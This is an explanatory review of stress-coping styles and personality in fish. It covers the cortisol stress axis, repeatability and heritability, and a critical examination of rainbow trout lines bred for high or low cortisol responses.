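# Stress-coping styles in fish and the physiological basis of personality traits

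## Coping styles and the stress response in fish

Stress-coping styles are lasting differences between individual animals in their behavioural and physiological responses to threat. When two fish of the same species and size meet the same danger, such as a net or a bird at the surface, one can dart away or attack while the other stops moving. *Testing the stability of behavioural coping style across stress contexts*, a study of guppies, describes both freezing and trying to escape as ways individuals may deal with a stressful tank.

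Seeing a fish freeze or flee once shows very little, since the same fish may respond differently the next day. Biologists are interested in differences that last, as when a fish that fled last week flees again this week and avoids a strange object as readily as a net. In trout, zebrafish and several other species, they have linked such lasting differences to the stress hormone cortisol, to serotonin (a chemical that nerve cells use to signal each other) and to inherited variation. These findings bear on what a word like "bold" means when people apply it to an animal, and whether knowing an internal cause gives them better grounds for using it.

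### Personality, boldness, syndromes and styles

Animal personality means differences in behaviour between individuals that persist over time and across situations. Winberg and Hubená (2026), in *Integrating behaviour, physiology, and immune response to social stress in fish*, trace the usual list of traits to a 2007 framework by Réale and colleagues, which has five: activity, aggression, boldness, exploration and sociability. Each trait is a scale from low to high, and each animal keeps a fairly steady place on it.

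Boldness is readiness to take risks. Researchers score it by how soon a fish feeds in an unfamiliar tank, how long it waits to leave a shelter after being chased with a net, or how closely it keeps to the walls of an open arena. Prentice, Houslay and Wilson (2022), in *Exploiting animal personality to reduce chronic stress in captive fish populations*, explain that personality traits are latent, meaning that researchers cannot observe them directly and instead infer them from measurable behaviour. Researchers can therefore make two mistakes, known together as the "jingle-jangle fallacies". They may give one label to tests that measure different traits, or different labels to tests that measure the same trait.

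A behavioural syndrome is a set of different behaviours that correlate across individuals. A coping style is a set of behavioural and physiological stress responses that go together and stay consistent over time. For example, if some trout in a population consistently feed sooner than others in a strange tank, the population shows personality variation in boldness. If the trout that feed soonest also bite intruders most, the population has a behavioural syndrome. If those same trout also reliably release less cortisol under stress, it has coping styles. Showing that a population has coping styles takes the most evidence, because both behaviour and physiology must be measured repeatedly in the same animals. *Coping styles in farmed fish* (Castanheira, Conceição and colleagues, 2015) reports that many authors have used the terms more or less as synonyms, with physiologists and agricultural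 scientists preferring "coping style" and behavioural ecologists "behavioural syndrome".

### From rodents to fish

The idea of two coping styles came from research on mammals. The physiologist Walter Cannon described the fight-or-flight response, which in social animals goes with aggression and territorial defence. The physicians Engel and Schmale later described a "conservation-withdrawal" response, in which the animal keeps still and shows little aggression. Jim Henry, who studied social stress in animals and people, proposed that these were two distinct patterns of stress response. If so, a male's aggressiveness should go with the way he handles challenges of every kind. Benus tested this prediction on house mice from two lines, one selected for attacking an intruder quickly and the other for attacking slowly.

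This result and similar work on rats were the basis for *Coping styles in animals* (Koolhaas, Korte and colleagues, 1999), the review from which most fish researchers take their terms. It defines a coping style as "a coherent set of behavioral and physiological stress responses" that is consistent over time and typical of a particular group of individuals.

In one experiment in the review, a small electrified prod was placed in the home cage of a wild-type rat. The rat sniffed at it, received a mild shock, and could then avoid another by staying in a corner or burying the prod under bedding. Aggressive males spent most of the ten minutes burying, while non-aggressive males sat still. A rat's quickness to attack and the time it spent burying correlated at 0.72. Both tactics prevented further shocks equally well, which is why the review treats them as different ways of coping.

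Koolhaas and colleagues replaced the older terms "active" and "passive" with "proactive" and "reactive". They considered the fundamental difference to be how far the surroundings guide behaviour. Proactive animals form routines and follow them with little regard to changes around them, while reactive animals keep responding to their surroundings. They used this difference to explain why aggressive mice do well in stable colonies and non-aggressive mice do well in unpredictable conditions such as migration. They did not think of a style as a fixed reflex, though. Proactive rats also froze when the cage had no sawdust for burying the shock prod.

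The 1999 review covered fish only briefly. Its table of species included the stickleback and the rainbow trout, but with less evidence than for mice, rats or pigs. By 2015, Castanheira and colleagues could also cite work on carp, tilapia, catfish, perch, salmon, halibut, sea bass and sea bream. Some of the tests were adapted from those used on farm animals. In the pig "back-test", a handler holds a piglet on its back and counts its struggles. In the fish version, an experimenter holds each fish out of the water in a net and records how soon it tries to escape, how often, and for how long in total. Other tests can be run on groups. In one, experimenters lower the oxygen on one side of a divided tank and note which fish leave for the other side. In another, the fish start in a dark chamber and can go through an opening into an exposed area where food arrives.

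Individuals can differ consistently without falling into two distinct types. Early studies of wild house mice found two clusters of attack times, but Koolhaas and colleagues pointed out that this was partly an artefact, because observers stop timing at a set maximum and record the same value for every animal that has not attacked by then. Among 2,500 laboratory-bred wild-type rats, they found three peaks above a certain age, with a clear intermediate group. For most fish species, Castanheira and colleagues describe a continuous spread with the majority of individuals in the middle, so "proactive" and "reactive" are best read as two ends of a scale.

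### What the model predicts

The coping-style model makes predictions about hormones and nerves as well as behaviour. The sympathetic nervous system is the branch that speeds the heart and releases adrenaline and noradrenaline; the parasympathetic branch slows things down. Glucocorticoids are the steroid hormones that the body releases more slowly under stress, chiefly corticosterone in rats and mice and cortisol in fish and people. For rodents and farm animals the 1999 predictions come to this:

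| Measure | Proactive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression | High | Low |
| Response to threat | Active avoidance | Immobility |
| Routines | Form readily | Form less readily |
| Flexibility | Low | High |
| Sympathetic reactivity | High | Low |
| Parasympathetic reactivity | Low | High |
| Resting glucocorticoid activity | Low | Normal |
| Glucocorticoid response to a stressor | Low | High |

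The last two rows are separate predictions, and the evidence for them was already uneven in 1999. Rats that buried the prod had high noradrenaline and relatively low corticosterone, and rats that froze had the reverse. The results in pigs were less consistent. Hessing and colleagues found higher resting cortisol in piglets that struggled little in the back-test, but no clear difference in their response to stress. Ruis and colleagues, who studied females, found a larger response in the piglets that struggled little.

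Reviews of fish repeat the same predictions. Winberg and Hubená describe proactive fish as having strong sympathetic activation and a modest release of cortisol, although they found conflicting reports on oxygen consumption and memory. Boldness is a proactive trait, so Boulton, Couto and colleagues (2015), in *How integrated are behavioral and endocrine stress response traits?*, took the model to predict lower cortisol activity in bolder fish. Prentice and colleagues instead describe proactive animals as having higher glucocorticoid levels. This contradicts the 1999 table and the other fish reviews, and is probably an error rather than a rival hypothesis.

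### The hormone chain

In fish, cortisol is the end product of the hypothalamus-pituitary-interrenal (HPI) axis, the counterpart of the mammalian hypothalamus-pituitary-adrenal (HPA) axis.

1. A threat activates nerve cells in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, which release corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF).
2. CRF acts on cells in the pituitary gland, just below, and these release adrenocorticotropic hormone (ACTH) into the blood.
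3. ACTH reaches the interrenal cells, which lie in the front part of the kidney and do the work of the mammalian adrenal cortex. They make cortisol from cholesterol and let it out into the blood.
4. Cortisol enters cells throughout the body, brain included, and binds to two kinds of receptor, glucocorticoid and mineralocorticoid. The bound receptors switch genes on and off, and among other effects the fish frees stored energy.
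5. Cortisol also acts back on the hypothalamus and pituitary and reduces the output of CRF and ACTH. This negative feedback brings the level down again after the threat has passed.

Nerves run directly to the cells that release adrenaline and noradrenaline, so these hormones surge within seconds, whereas cortisol takes minutes to build up.

Individuals could differ at any step in the chain from CRF to cortisol. A fish with a high cortisol response may release more CRF, have interrenal cells that react more strongly to the same amount of ACTH, or have weak feedback. Injecting ACTH helps to distinguish these causes because it bypasses the brain. When Ruis and colleagues gave pigs a high dose, the animals that had struggled little still produced more cortisol, which suggests that the difference lies at least partly in the adrenal gland. According to the review *Central corticotropin releasing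 factor and social stress*, CRF controls movement as well as hormone release. A variant in the CRF system could therefore change both a fish's cortisol and its activity, without either one causing the other.

Koolhaas and colleagues suspected that the hormone influences behaviour more directly. Rats without adrenal glands freeze for a shorter time when frightened, and corticosterone restores the freezing. Blocking the mineralocorticoid receptor also shortens freezing, while blocking the glucocorticoid receptor has no effect. Koolhaas and colleagues attribute this difference to timing. In parts of the rat brain, the mineralocorticoid receptor binds corticosterone about ten times more tightly than the glucocorticoid receptor does, so the low levels present before any threat already fill it almost completely. The glucocorticoid receptor fills only at the high levels that arrive several minutes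 later, which is too late for an animal that freezes at the sudden sight of a predator. A cortisol peak therefore cannot cause a freeze that came before it, although the two may share a cause, and earlier exposure to the hormone may have prepared the behaviour.

### Measuring cortisol

Researchers measure cortisol in fish in three main ways, and each gives different information. A blood sample gives the plasma concentration at one moment. This is the most direct measure, but cortisol rises and then falls after a stressor, so two fish with equal values half an hour later may have reached different peaks, or one fish's level may still be rising while the other's is falling. Catching and handling a fish also triggers a stress response, so researchers must draw blood quickly to measure a true resting value. The method also kills very small fish.

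For small species such as zebrafish, laboratories often kill the animal and extract cortisol from the whole body. Because each fish yields only one value, researchers cannot test whether an individual responds consistently over time, and resting and stressed values have to come from different fish.

The third method collects the steroid that fish release into the water. Boulton and colleagues used it on *Xiphophorus birchmanni*, a freshwater fish that weighs little more than a gram. They kept each male in a beaker holding 500 millilitres of clean water under a dark net for 60 minutes, tested its behaviour, and then collected hormone for another 60 minutes in a second beaker. They repeated this five times at four-day intervals, which no lethal method would allow. Each sample covers an hour, so it combines the peak of the hormone response with the recovery. The sample taken before the test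 also includes any hormone released in response to capture and the unfamiliar beaker. Larger fish may also release more hormone because of their size.

No one had used the method on this species, so the team also held 26 other fish in beakers and compared cortisol in the water with cortisol in whole-body extracts. The antibody used to detect cortisol also bound one of its chemical precursors 54% as strongly, so the team used chromatography to separate the steroids before the assay. In these samples, the antibody reacted only with the fraction that travelled with cortisol.

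With any of the three methods, a measurement from a single day may reflect conditions that day more than lasting differences between fish. Boulton and colleagues found cortisol so weakly repeatable over their full sampling period that they warned against drawing conclusions about individuals from single observations.

### Repeatability and heritability

Repeatability puts a number on this problem. It is the share of all variation in a measure that lies between individuals and not within them:

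R = V_I / (V_I + V_R)

Here V_I is the variance among individuals in their true average values, and V_R is the residual variance, the scatter of each individual's scores around its own average. R ranges from 0, where a fish's identity does not help predict its score, to 1, where each fish gets the same score every time it is tested.

Three fish might each be tested twice for how many minutes they wait before feeding in a strange tank. Fish A waits 2 and then 6 minutes, fish B 6 and 10, and fish C 10 and 14. The variance within each fish is 8, so V_R = 8. The fish's averages are 4, 8 and 12, which have a variance of 16. Part of that 16 is due to chance, because each average comes from only two scores. The chance part is V_R divided by the number of tests, or 8 / 2 = 4, which leaves a between-fish variance of V_I = 12. Repeatability is therefore R = 12 / (12 + 8) = 0.6, meaning that 60% of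 the variation lies between the fish, even though A's second score and B's first are both 6 minutes. Prentice and colleagues show a similar result in real data from 24 zebrafish, each observed in six trials in an open arena, where time spent in the middle had an adjusted repeatability of 0.56.

A low R can mean that individuals are inconsistent, or that they are consistent but differ little from one another. Averaging repeated tests of each fish reduces the effect of inconsistency. In the example, lasting differences between fish account for 60% of the variance in a single test and 12 / (12 + 4), or 75%, of the variance in the average of two tests.

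Heritability is the share of all variation in a trait that is due to the additive effects of genes, meaning the effects that add up across genes and that parents pass on predictably:

h² = V_A / (V_I + V_R)

V_A is this additive genetic variance. It is part of V_I, which also includes variance from other genetic effects and from lasting environmental influences, such as the conditions in which a fish grew up. Repeatability therefore sets an upper limit on heritability. If V_A in the feeding example were 5, heritability would be 5 / 20 = 0.25, below the limit of 0.6. A breeder who chose parents that fed four minutes sooner than average could then expect their offspring to feed about one minute sooner (0.25 × 4) than the rest of the stock.

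Selection on one trait may also change another, which geneticists call a correlated response. The usual reason is a gene that affects both traits. It can also happen because variants of separate genes occur together in a population more often than expected by chance, in which case the two traits share no biological mechanism. If a coping style has a genetic basis, breeding fish for high or low cortisol should also change their behaviour, and vice versa.

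### Style and strength as separate dimensions

Early evidence challenged the single scale from proactive to reactive. The 1999 review itself reported work by Steimer and colleagues, who tested coping and anxiety in rats from two lines, one selected for high and one for low avoidance of shocks. They found two independent dimensions of behaviour, each of which grouped the rats into different clusters. Later evidence on hormones has also been mixed. *Non-Invasive Assessment of Adrenal Activity in the Subterranean Rodent Ctenomys talarum* (2026) cites rodent studies that support the original link between behaviour and hormone reactivity, others that show the opposite, and others that find no association.

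Koolhaas, de Boer and colleagues (2010), in *Neuroendocrinology of coping styles*, revised the scheme to allow for this. They separated the quality of a response to challenge, which they called coping style, from its quantity, which they called stress reactivity, and held that the two vary independently. Other researchers have named this the "two-tier" model. An animal may be proactive and strongly reactive to stress, fleeing hard with a large hormonal surge, or proactive with hardly any surge, and the same goes for an animal that freezes. ("Reactive" as the name of a style and "reactivity" as the strength of a response are easy to confuse, and they mean different things.)

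If cortisol output measures the strength of the response, the 1999 scale predicts that bold fish will show a smaller cortisol response than shy ones, while the two-tier model predicts almost no correlation between boldness and cortisol. A clear positive correlation would count against both.

The revised two-tier model fits the mixed findings better but makes a weaker prediction. A noisy hormone assay, a test that fails to measure boldness, or too few fish can also produce an absence of correlation, so a null result supports the model only if the study could have detected a link. The two dimensions are also hard to separate in practice. Prentice and colleagues doubt that experimenters can readily distinguish a difference in the style of a behavioural response from a difference in its magnitude. For example, a fish that bolts across the tank when its neighbour merely drifts away may have a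 different style, or the same style at greater strength. Selective breeding avoids part of this difficulty because the breeder can choose fish on cortisol alone, without classifying their behaviour, and then see whether their descendants' behaviour changes.

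## Trout bred for a high or low cortisol response

In 1996 Tom Pottinger and Toby Carrick, at a freshwater laboratory on Windermere in north-west England, began breeding rainbow trout according to how much cortisol they released under stress. They wanted fish that would do better on farms, where some stress is unavoidable and long exposure to it harms growth, reproduction and resistance to disease. They produced a high-responding (HR) line and a low-responding (LR) line, which biologists have since compared in fights, feeding tests, learning tests and unfamiliar surroundings.

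### Selecting on a hormone and testing behaviour

If the offspring of high-cortisol parents behave differently from the offspring of low-cortisol parents, and both groups grew up in the same conditions, the difference may be a correlated response. For one generation of selection, the expected change in behaviour is:

CR = i × h_C × h_B × r_A × σ_B

Here i is how far the chosen parents are from the average cortisol response, in standard deviations. h_C and h_B are the square roots of the heritabilities of the cortisol response and the behaviour, and σ_B is the standard deviation of the behaviour. The genetic correlation, r_A, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the inherited parts of the two traits vary together. If it is zero, the behaviour should not change, however strictly the breeder selects on cortisol.

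Suppose a breeder picks parents whose cortisol response is 1.5 standard deviations above average. If the cortisol response has a heritability of 0.4, the behaviour has a heritability of 0.25, and the genetic correlation between them is 0.5, the behaviour should shift by 1.5 × 0.63 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.24 standard deviations. Two lines selected in opposite directions would then differ by about half a standard deviation. An experimenter testing 20 fish from each line would detect a gap of that size only about three times in ten, so a null result from a small test is weak evidence that two traits are genetically unrelated. A moderate genetic correlation would not normally produce a very large gap after one or two generations, so such a gap needs further explanation.

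### Choosing the parents

Pottinger and Carrick (1999), in *Modification of the plasma cortisol response to stress in rainbow trout*, describe how they founded the lines. They implanted electronic tags in 250 two-year-old Stirling-strain trout and divided the fish among ten tanks, separating the sexes as well as they could by appearance. Once a month from March to July, they moved the fish, six or seven at a time, into 50-litre tanks for three hours, then took blood. They averaged each fish's five cortisol values and, in each home tank, marked the four fish with the highest averages as HR and the four with the lowest as LR.

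A fungal disease then killed 80% of the males but only 2% of the females, including fish so ill that the researchers had to kill them. Pottinger and Carrick obtained 100 replacement fish of the same age from a different strain, Stannan, tested them in the same way from June to October, and took all the fathers from this group.

The selected females averaged 116 nanograms of cortisol per millilitre of plasma (ng/ml) in the HR group and 56 in the LR group. The selected males differed less, averaging 69 and 45 ng/ml. Pottinger and Carrick suggest that the season may have lowered the males' values, since male sex hormones rise as trout mature later in the year and are known to dampen the cortisol response.

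The researchers then paired one female with one male from the same group, so that each family consisted of full siblings with known parents. They started with 24 families per line but discarded nine from each at random for lack of space and staff. They also lost one more batch of LR eggs, which left 15 HR and 14 LR families. For comparison, they bred six families from randomly chosen parents that belonged to neither group.

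### What the offspring inherited

The first test of the offspring gave the opposite of the expected result. At five months the fish weighed about ten grams, too little to give a usable blood sample, so Pottinger and Carrick confined them in beakers for three hours and extracted steroid from their whole bodies. The extracts from the LR offspring contained more steroid (131 ng per ml) than those from the HR offspring (97 ng per ml). They thought a real reversal unlikely and suggested that a whole-body extract includes steroid from tissues other than blood, and that the two lines may distribute cortisol or break it down differently. They did not test this explanation, but the later results make it plausible. If it is right, the whole-body method that laboratories use for very small fish can distinguish stressed from unstressed animals and still rank two groups of stressed animals in the wrong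 order.

By the next five tests, spread over a year, the fish were large enough for blood sampling. The HR offspring had higher plasma cortisol every time, although levels in both lines changed a great deal between tests. HR fish averaged 93 ng/ml in September 1997 and 310 ng/ml in May 1998, then returned to about the earlier value in September 1998.

Pottinger and Carrick included the unselected families in the test of October 1997. Cortisol averaged 178 ng/ml in HR fish, 126 in unselected fish and 81 in LR fish, but the HR and LR figures cover only the six most divergent families in each line. Families within each line varied so much that the lowest HR families overlapped with the highest LR families. To sharpen the contrast, Pottinger and Carrick ranked the families by their averages over all five tests and used only those six per line from then on. October was one of the five tests, so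 a family that happened to score unusually high or low that month was more likely to be selected, and the figures therefore overstate the inherited difference. Across all 29 families, LR offspring were only about 25% below HR offspring, compared with roughly 50% for the selected families.

They also followed fish from the chosen families through four hours of confinement. The two lines had nearly the same resting cortisol (8.0 and 8.1 ng/ml). After an hour, cortisol had risen steeply in both lines and was 179 ng/ml higher in the HR fish. The gap lasted while levels in both lines slowly declined. Selection therefore changed the level cortisol reached but had no visible effect on how fast it rose.

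### How heritable the response is

To estimate heritability, Pottinger and Carrick plotted each family's average cortisol response against the average of its two parents and fitted a straight line. They reported a heritability of 0.41, but this is the line's r-squared, whereas heritability is usually estimated from the slope.

The slope is the right measure because it shows how much of the parents' advantage reaches their offspring, which is what heritability predicts. The r-squared measures how tightly the families cluster around the line, whatever its slope. A breeder could raise the r-squared without any genetic change by testing more offspring per family, which reduces scatter in the averages, or by breeding only from extreme parents, which spreads the points further along the line.

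The slope in this experiment was 0.90, which at face value would mean that the cortisol response is almost entirely heritable. That is probably too high. The offspring had higher cortisol than their parents overall, and anything that multiplies every offspring's cortisol by the same factor also multiplies the differences between families, which makes the line steeper. Proportional differences are less sensitive to this. The average response of the selected LR parents was 45% below that of the HR parents. At these parental averages, the fitted line gives about 157 ng/ml for HR offspring and 119 for LR offspring, a difference of 24%. By this rough calculation, about half of the proportional gap between the parents passed to the next generation.

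Other estimates are similar. In the second generation, Pottinger and Carrick found a slope of 0.56 and reported a heritability of 0.6, although they confined the parents for two to three hours and the offspring for only one. They also cite an estimate of 0.56 by Fevolden and colleagues for three-year-old trout in seawater. The high heritability surprised them because natural selection tends to reduce heritable variation in traits that matter greatly for survival. They speculated that the exact size of the cortisol response may not be critical to trout in the wild.

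### Where the lines differ in the hormone chain

Selection could have altered any step between the hypothalamus and the cells in the kidney that make cortisol. Pottinger and Carrick, in *ACTH does not mediate divergent stress responsiveness in rainbow trout*, looked for the altered step by confining 18 fish of each line for three hours and taking blood five times. Cortisol climbed to 167 ng/ml in the HR fish and 103 ng/ml in the LR fish. ACTH, the pituitary hormone that triggers cortisol release, reached nearly the same peak in both, at 153 and 142 pg/ml. They took no samples between the start and 30 minutes, and ACTH begins to rise well before then, so they could have missed a brief early difference.

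The researchers then bypassed the brain and pituitary. They injected fish with dexamethasone, a synthetic steroid that mimics cortisol's negative feedback and so shuts down the fish's own ACTH. A day later they gave each fish a dose of ACTH proportional to its weight. Two hours after that, the HR fish had 233 ng/ml of cortisol and the LR fish had 122 ng/ml. In fish given dexamethasone and then only a salt solution, cortisol stayed below 10 ng/ml in both lines, which confirms that the drug had suppressed their own ACTH.

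The same amount of ACTH produced almost twice as much cortisol in the HR fish, so at least part of the difference arises in the interrenal cells or at a later step. HR trout may have more interrenal tissue, their interrenal cells may be more sensitive to ACTH or able to make more steroid, or they may clear cortisol from the blood more slowly. Pottinger and Carrick did not distinguish between these possibilities. Ruis's pigs showed a similar pattern.

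Given this result, selection must have changed behaviour either through the effect of the extra cortisol on the brain or through other differences in the brain itself. In *Behavioral and Neuroendocrine Correlates of Selection for Stress Responsiveness in Rainbow Trout*, Øverli, Winberg and Pottinger (2005) found brain differences between the lines, including a larger rise in serotonin in some brain regions of HR fish after stress.

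### Growth, fights and feeding

Growth gave the first hint that the lines behaved differently. Pottinger (2006), in *Context dependent differences in growth of two rainbow trout (Oncorhynchus mykiss) lines*, found over two generations that the lines grew equally well in separate tanks, but LR fish outgrew HR fish when they shared one. This suggests that the LR fish were better at competing for food, since differences in appetite or metabolism should also affect growth in separate tanks.

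Pottinger and Carrick (2001), in *Stress responsiveness affects dominant-subordinate relationships in rainbow trout*, tested this by staging contests between second-generation fish. They placed an HR fish and an LR fish of the same length, 11.6 cm on average, on either side of a black partition in a 63-litre tank. After four days they removed the partition, waited three hours and then watched the pair for two five-minute periods. Two observers, who did not know each fish's line, gave points for swimming in mid-water, moving around, chasing or biting, and reaching food first.

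In 46 of the 47 completed trials one fish was clearly dominant, and in 43 of those it was the LR fish. Median blood cortisol was 22.1 ng/ml in subordinate fish and 4.6 in dominant fish, which supported the observers' scores. Other HR and LR fish that had spent the same time behind partitions without meeting an opponent had equally low cortisol, so the lines did not differ significantly before the trials.

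The observers did not record the first three hours, when the pairs settled their rank, and they noted whether attacks occurred but did not count them. The experiment therefore measured dominance, which a fish can gain because its opponent gives way. Pottinger and Carrick could not tell whether selection had made the LR line more aggressive, the HR line more submissive, or both. Contests against unselected trout would have helped answer this.

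While the fish lived behind their partitions, 12 LR fish and 5 HR fish refused all food, although a proactive, bold line would be expected to start eating sooner. The LR fish went on to dominate in every one of these pairs, so eagerness to feed in a new tank cannot have decided the contests.

Øverli, Pottinger and colleagues (2002), in *Differences in behaviour between rainbow trout selected for high- and low-stress responsiveness*, found the opposite for feeding. They kept adult females of the first generation each alone in an observation tank, where 40% of the LR fish and none of the HR fish took food. The two experiments used fish of different ages and generations, and either difference could matter. Together they do not support a general rule that LR trout feed sooner in a strange place.

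After six days alone, the same females moved about equally in both lines. The next day the experimenters put a smaller trout into each tank, and the HR fish moved more than the LR fish. None of the residents attacked the intruder, which Øverli and colleagues attributed to chronic stress or to the fish not being in a territorial state. The difference in movement is hard to reconcile with the usual scale, on which proactive animals respond to a challenge with more activity. In their 2005 review, Øverli and colleagues nonetheless list the LR fish's weaker response to an intruder among the behavioural differences that selection produced, and they consider the overall pattern similar to mammalian coping styles.

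### Memory of a warning

Coping-style theory predicts that proactive animals form routines and keep them when circumstances change. Moreira, Pulman and Pottinger (2004) tested a similar idea in *Extinction of a conditioned response in rainbow trout*. They taught trout that a harmless event predicted stress, then measured how long the learned response lasted.

The experimenters first needed a signal that trout would notice in large outdoor tanks. After six days of training, a light above the tank had no effect on cortisol, but turning off the water supply for five minutes worked. In training, they turned off the water, drained the tank so that the fish were out of water for a minute, and then kept them in 10 cm of water for about 25 minutes. A trained fish should release cortisol when the water stops, even if nothing follows. In preliminary trials, eight days of training were too few to produce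 this response, while 12 and 18 days were enough.

For the main experiment, the researchers trained HR and LR trout for 18 days, in four tanks of 60 fish per line. At least 70% of the fish in both lines learned the association. On the day after training, and then once a week for four weeks, the researchers turned off the water without the stressor and took blood from ten new fish per tank half an hour later. Both lines still responded after a week. After two weeks, average cortisol in the HR fish had fallen to the level of undisturbed fish, but it remained high in the LR fish. By three weeks, the LR average had fallen as well.

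Moreira and colleagues also classed each fish as stressed or unstressed. They set a separate cortisol threshold for each line, at the point where the distributions for known undisturbed and known stressed fish crossed. Separate thresholds allowed for the lower cortisol of stressed LR fish. At two and three weeks, significantly more LR than HR fish were classed as stressed, and at three weeks no HR fish were.

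Cortisol both defined the lines and served as the measure of memory, which could have biased the comparison. The most obvious bias would have made the HR fish seem to remember longer, because they release more cortisol whenever they respond, yet they stopped responding sooner. Every weekly test also taught the fish that nothing followed the signal any more, so the LR trout may have remembered longer or may have been slower to learn that the danger was over. Slower learning would be closer to the routine-bound behaviour that the theory attributes to proactive animals.

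### Intruders and strange objects

Schjolden, Backström and colleagues (2005), in *Divergence in behavioural responses to stress in two strains of rainbow trout*, gave the same fish four different challenges, which is a stronger test of a coping style than any single experiment. They took 20 trout from the third generation of each line, housed them singly for two weeks, and then tested each fish with three days of rest between challenges. In its home tank, each fish first met an intruder about half its weight. Next, it could leave a bare cage in a seven-metre artificial stream and swim to a stone shelter. The experimenters then moved it to an empty, evenly lit tank for 12 minutes, and finally put an unfamiliar object into its home tank.

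| Measure | Setting | HR | LR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first attack on the intruder | Home tank | 490 s | 619 s | Not significant |
| Number of attacks over 30 minutes | Home tank | More | Fewer | Significant |
| Time before leaving the cage | Artificial stream | 899 s | 1,532 s | Significant |
| Distance swum in the first two minutes | Empty tank | 312 cm | 563 cm | Significant |
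| Time spent moving after the object appeared | Home tank | Similar | Similar | Not significant |

A final hour of confinement confirmed that the lines still differed in cortisol, at 74 ng/ml in HR fish and 33 in LR fish.

The aggression results do not match those of the dominance contests. LR fish attacked less often than HR fish, and the lines did not differ significantly in how soon they first attacked. Schjolden and colleagues consider the time to the first attack a better measure than the number of attacks, because attacks decrease once a resident is dominant. They suggest that LR fish may have become dominant sooner, but they did not measure when dominance was settled. All the intruders came from the HR line, so only HR residents faced a fish of their own line.

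Schjolden and colleagues explain the overall pattern by familiarity. The lines differed in the stream and the empty tank, both unfamiliar, but behaved alike in their home tanks apart from the number of attacks. House mice provide a precedent, since those selected for slow attack resembled fast-attacking mice in a familiar cage but not in a strange one. The explanation is reasonable, but it rests on only four tests, and their results can be interpreted in more than one way. An LR trout that stays in the cage longer would count as shy on most scales of boldness, but Schjolden and colleagues interpret this as rigidity, a proactive trait. If both leaving early and staying put can count as proactive, the test cannot refute the idea that LR fish are proactive.

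Thomson, Watts and colleagues (2011), in *Physiological and genetic correlates of boldness*, asked whether comparing line averages had hidden variation within the lines. They moved 44 HR and 33 LR trout into individual tanks. After at least a week, they lowered an unfamiliar object into each tank in two trials a week apart, using an orange bung in one and a toy-brick structure in the other. They called a fish bold if it came within 5 cm of the object in under 180 seconds in both trials, and shy if it had not done so by 300 seconds in either trial.

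Among HR fish, 15 were bold and 9 shy (63% bold), and among LR fish, 13 were bold and 4 shy (76% bold). The difference was in the expected direction but far from significant (p = 0.34). Only 41 of the 77 fish met the definition of bold or shy, so the test could have missed a real difference. Thomson and colleagues found no difference in cortisol between bold and shy fish, whether stressed or not. However, the test result and sample sizes published for the stressed fish are identical to those for a comparison of males and females, which looks like a copying error.

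The evidence that "bold" and "shy" fish behaved consistently is also weaker than it seems. To check consistency, Thomson and colleagues compared approach times between the two trials and found no significant difference. That result shows only that the group as a whole did not speed up or slow down. It could have been the same if half the fish had become faster and half slower. A repeatability estimate would have shown whether differences between individuals persisted across trials.

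### Gene activity in the brain

Thomson and colleagues also measured the activity of eight genes in the brains of the same fish. They chose genes linked to stress or to behaviour such as aggression, anxiety and memory, and six had differed between bold and shy trout in earlier work. Six of the eight were 1.9 to 5.9 times as active in LR brains as in HR brains, but none differed between bold and shy fish in this study.

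Surprisingly, the gene for vasotocin, a brain hormone that tends to reduce aggression in territorial fish, was more active in LR fish, although LR trout usually win contests with HR trout. The largest difference was in an immune gene with no obvious connection to boldness. The gene for POMC, the protein from which the pituitary makes ACTH, was about equally active in both lines, which is consistent with their equal ACTH levels. Because each measurement used a whole brain, opposite changes in different regions could have cancelled out.

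Resting cortisol in this study was higher in the LR fish than in the HR fish (3.2 against 1.3 ng/ml). It was equal in the 1999 experiment and higher in the HR fish in the ACTH experiment. The fish therefore show no stable difference in resting cortisol to match their difference in response, although the 1999 table of coping-style predictions implies lower resting levels in proactive animals.

### Other reasons two lines might differ

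Pottinger and Carrick considered three explanations for the dominance of low-responding (LR) fish in the contests. Cortisol might alter behaviour, some other part of the stress system might affect both cortisol and behaviour, or selection for cortisol response might have changed behaviour too without any functional link between them. The dominance of LR fish is part of a coping style with a shared mechanism only if one of the first two explanations is right.

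One comparison counts against a direct effect of cortisol. The responses of the HR and LR families overlapped, and fish from the HR family with the lowest response lost all four contests against LR fish from families with similar or lower responses. If the amount of cortisol decided the outcome, contests between families with similar responses should have been closer. Four contests are not many, and Pottinger and Carrick did not rule out an effect of cortisol, but a fish's line seems to have predicted the result better than its family's cortisol response did.

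Chance could produce a pattern like that. A population founded by a few animals inherits only the gene variants they happen to carry, an effect geneticists call drift. Pottinger and Carrick bred the second generation from "the two F1 families" (families of the first generation) with the most divergent responses, which could mean two families in each line or one. Even with two, each line would descend from only four fish, with eight copies of any given gene among them. A variant that made up a tenth of the copies in the original stock would then have a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of being absent from a line. Selection on cortisol within the chosen families was mild, since 30 of the 50 fish tested in each line qualified as parents. The lines, which Thomson and colleagues describe as inbred, could easily have come to differ in genes that affect behaviour but not cortisol.

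The standard safeguard is to found several HR and several LR lines from different parents and compare their behaviour. A correlated response to selection would shift all the HR lines one way and all the LR lines the other, whereas drift would shift each line at random. Pottinger and Carrick describe only one line of each kind, and testing more fish from the same two lines does not solve this problem. The 46 contests leave little doubt that these LR trout dominate these HR trout, but they count as only one comparison when judging how selection on cortisol affects dominance. The same limit applies to the gene activity and memory results.

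Some evidence suggests that drift is not the whole explanation. LR fish already outgrew HR fish in shared tanks in the first generation, which had more founders. In their 2005 review, Øverli and colleagues also point to similar links between cortisol and behaviour in unselected trout. The dominance of LR fish is also some evidence, because coping-style theory predicted it and drift was equally likely to favour HR fish. But this is not a strong test, since chance alone would produce the predicted result half the time. Other predictions failed, including those about attacks on intruders and refusal of food before the contests.

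Every family in both lines, like the unselected families, had a Stirling mother and a Stannan father, so the strains cannot account for a difference between the lines in the first generation. They cannot account for one in the second generation either, because all its parents were first-generation crosses that had inherited equally from both strains. In the third generation the mixture could matter. By then trout differ in which stretches of chromosome they have from each strain, and strains of rainbow trout are known to differ in their cortisol response. Selecting on cortisol could therefore favour stretches from one strain, along with any neighbouring genes for behaviour. Schjolden and colleagues tested fish from this generation.

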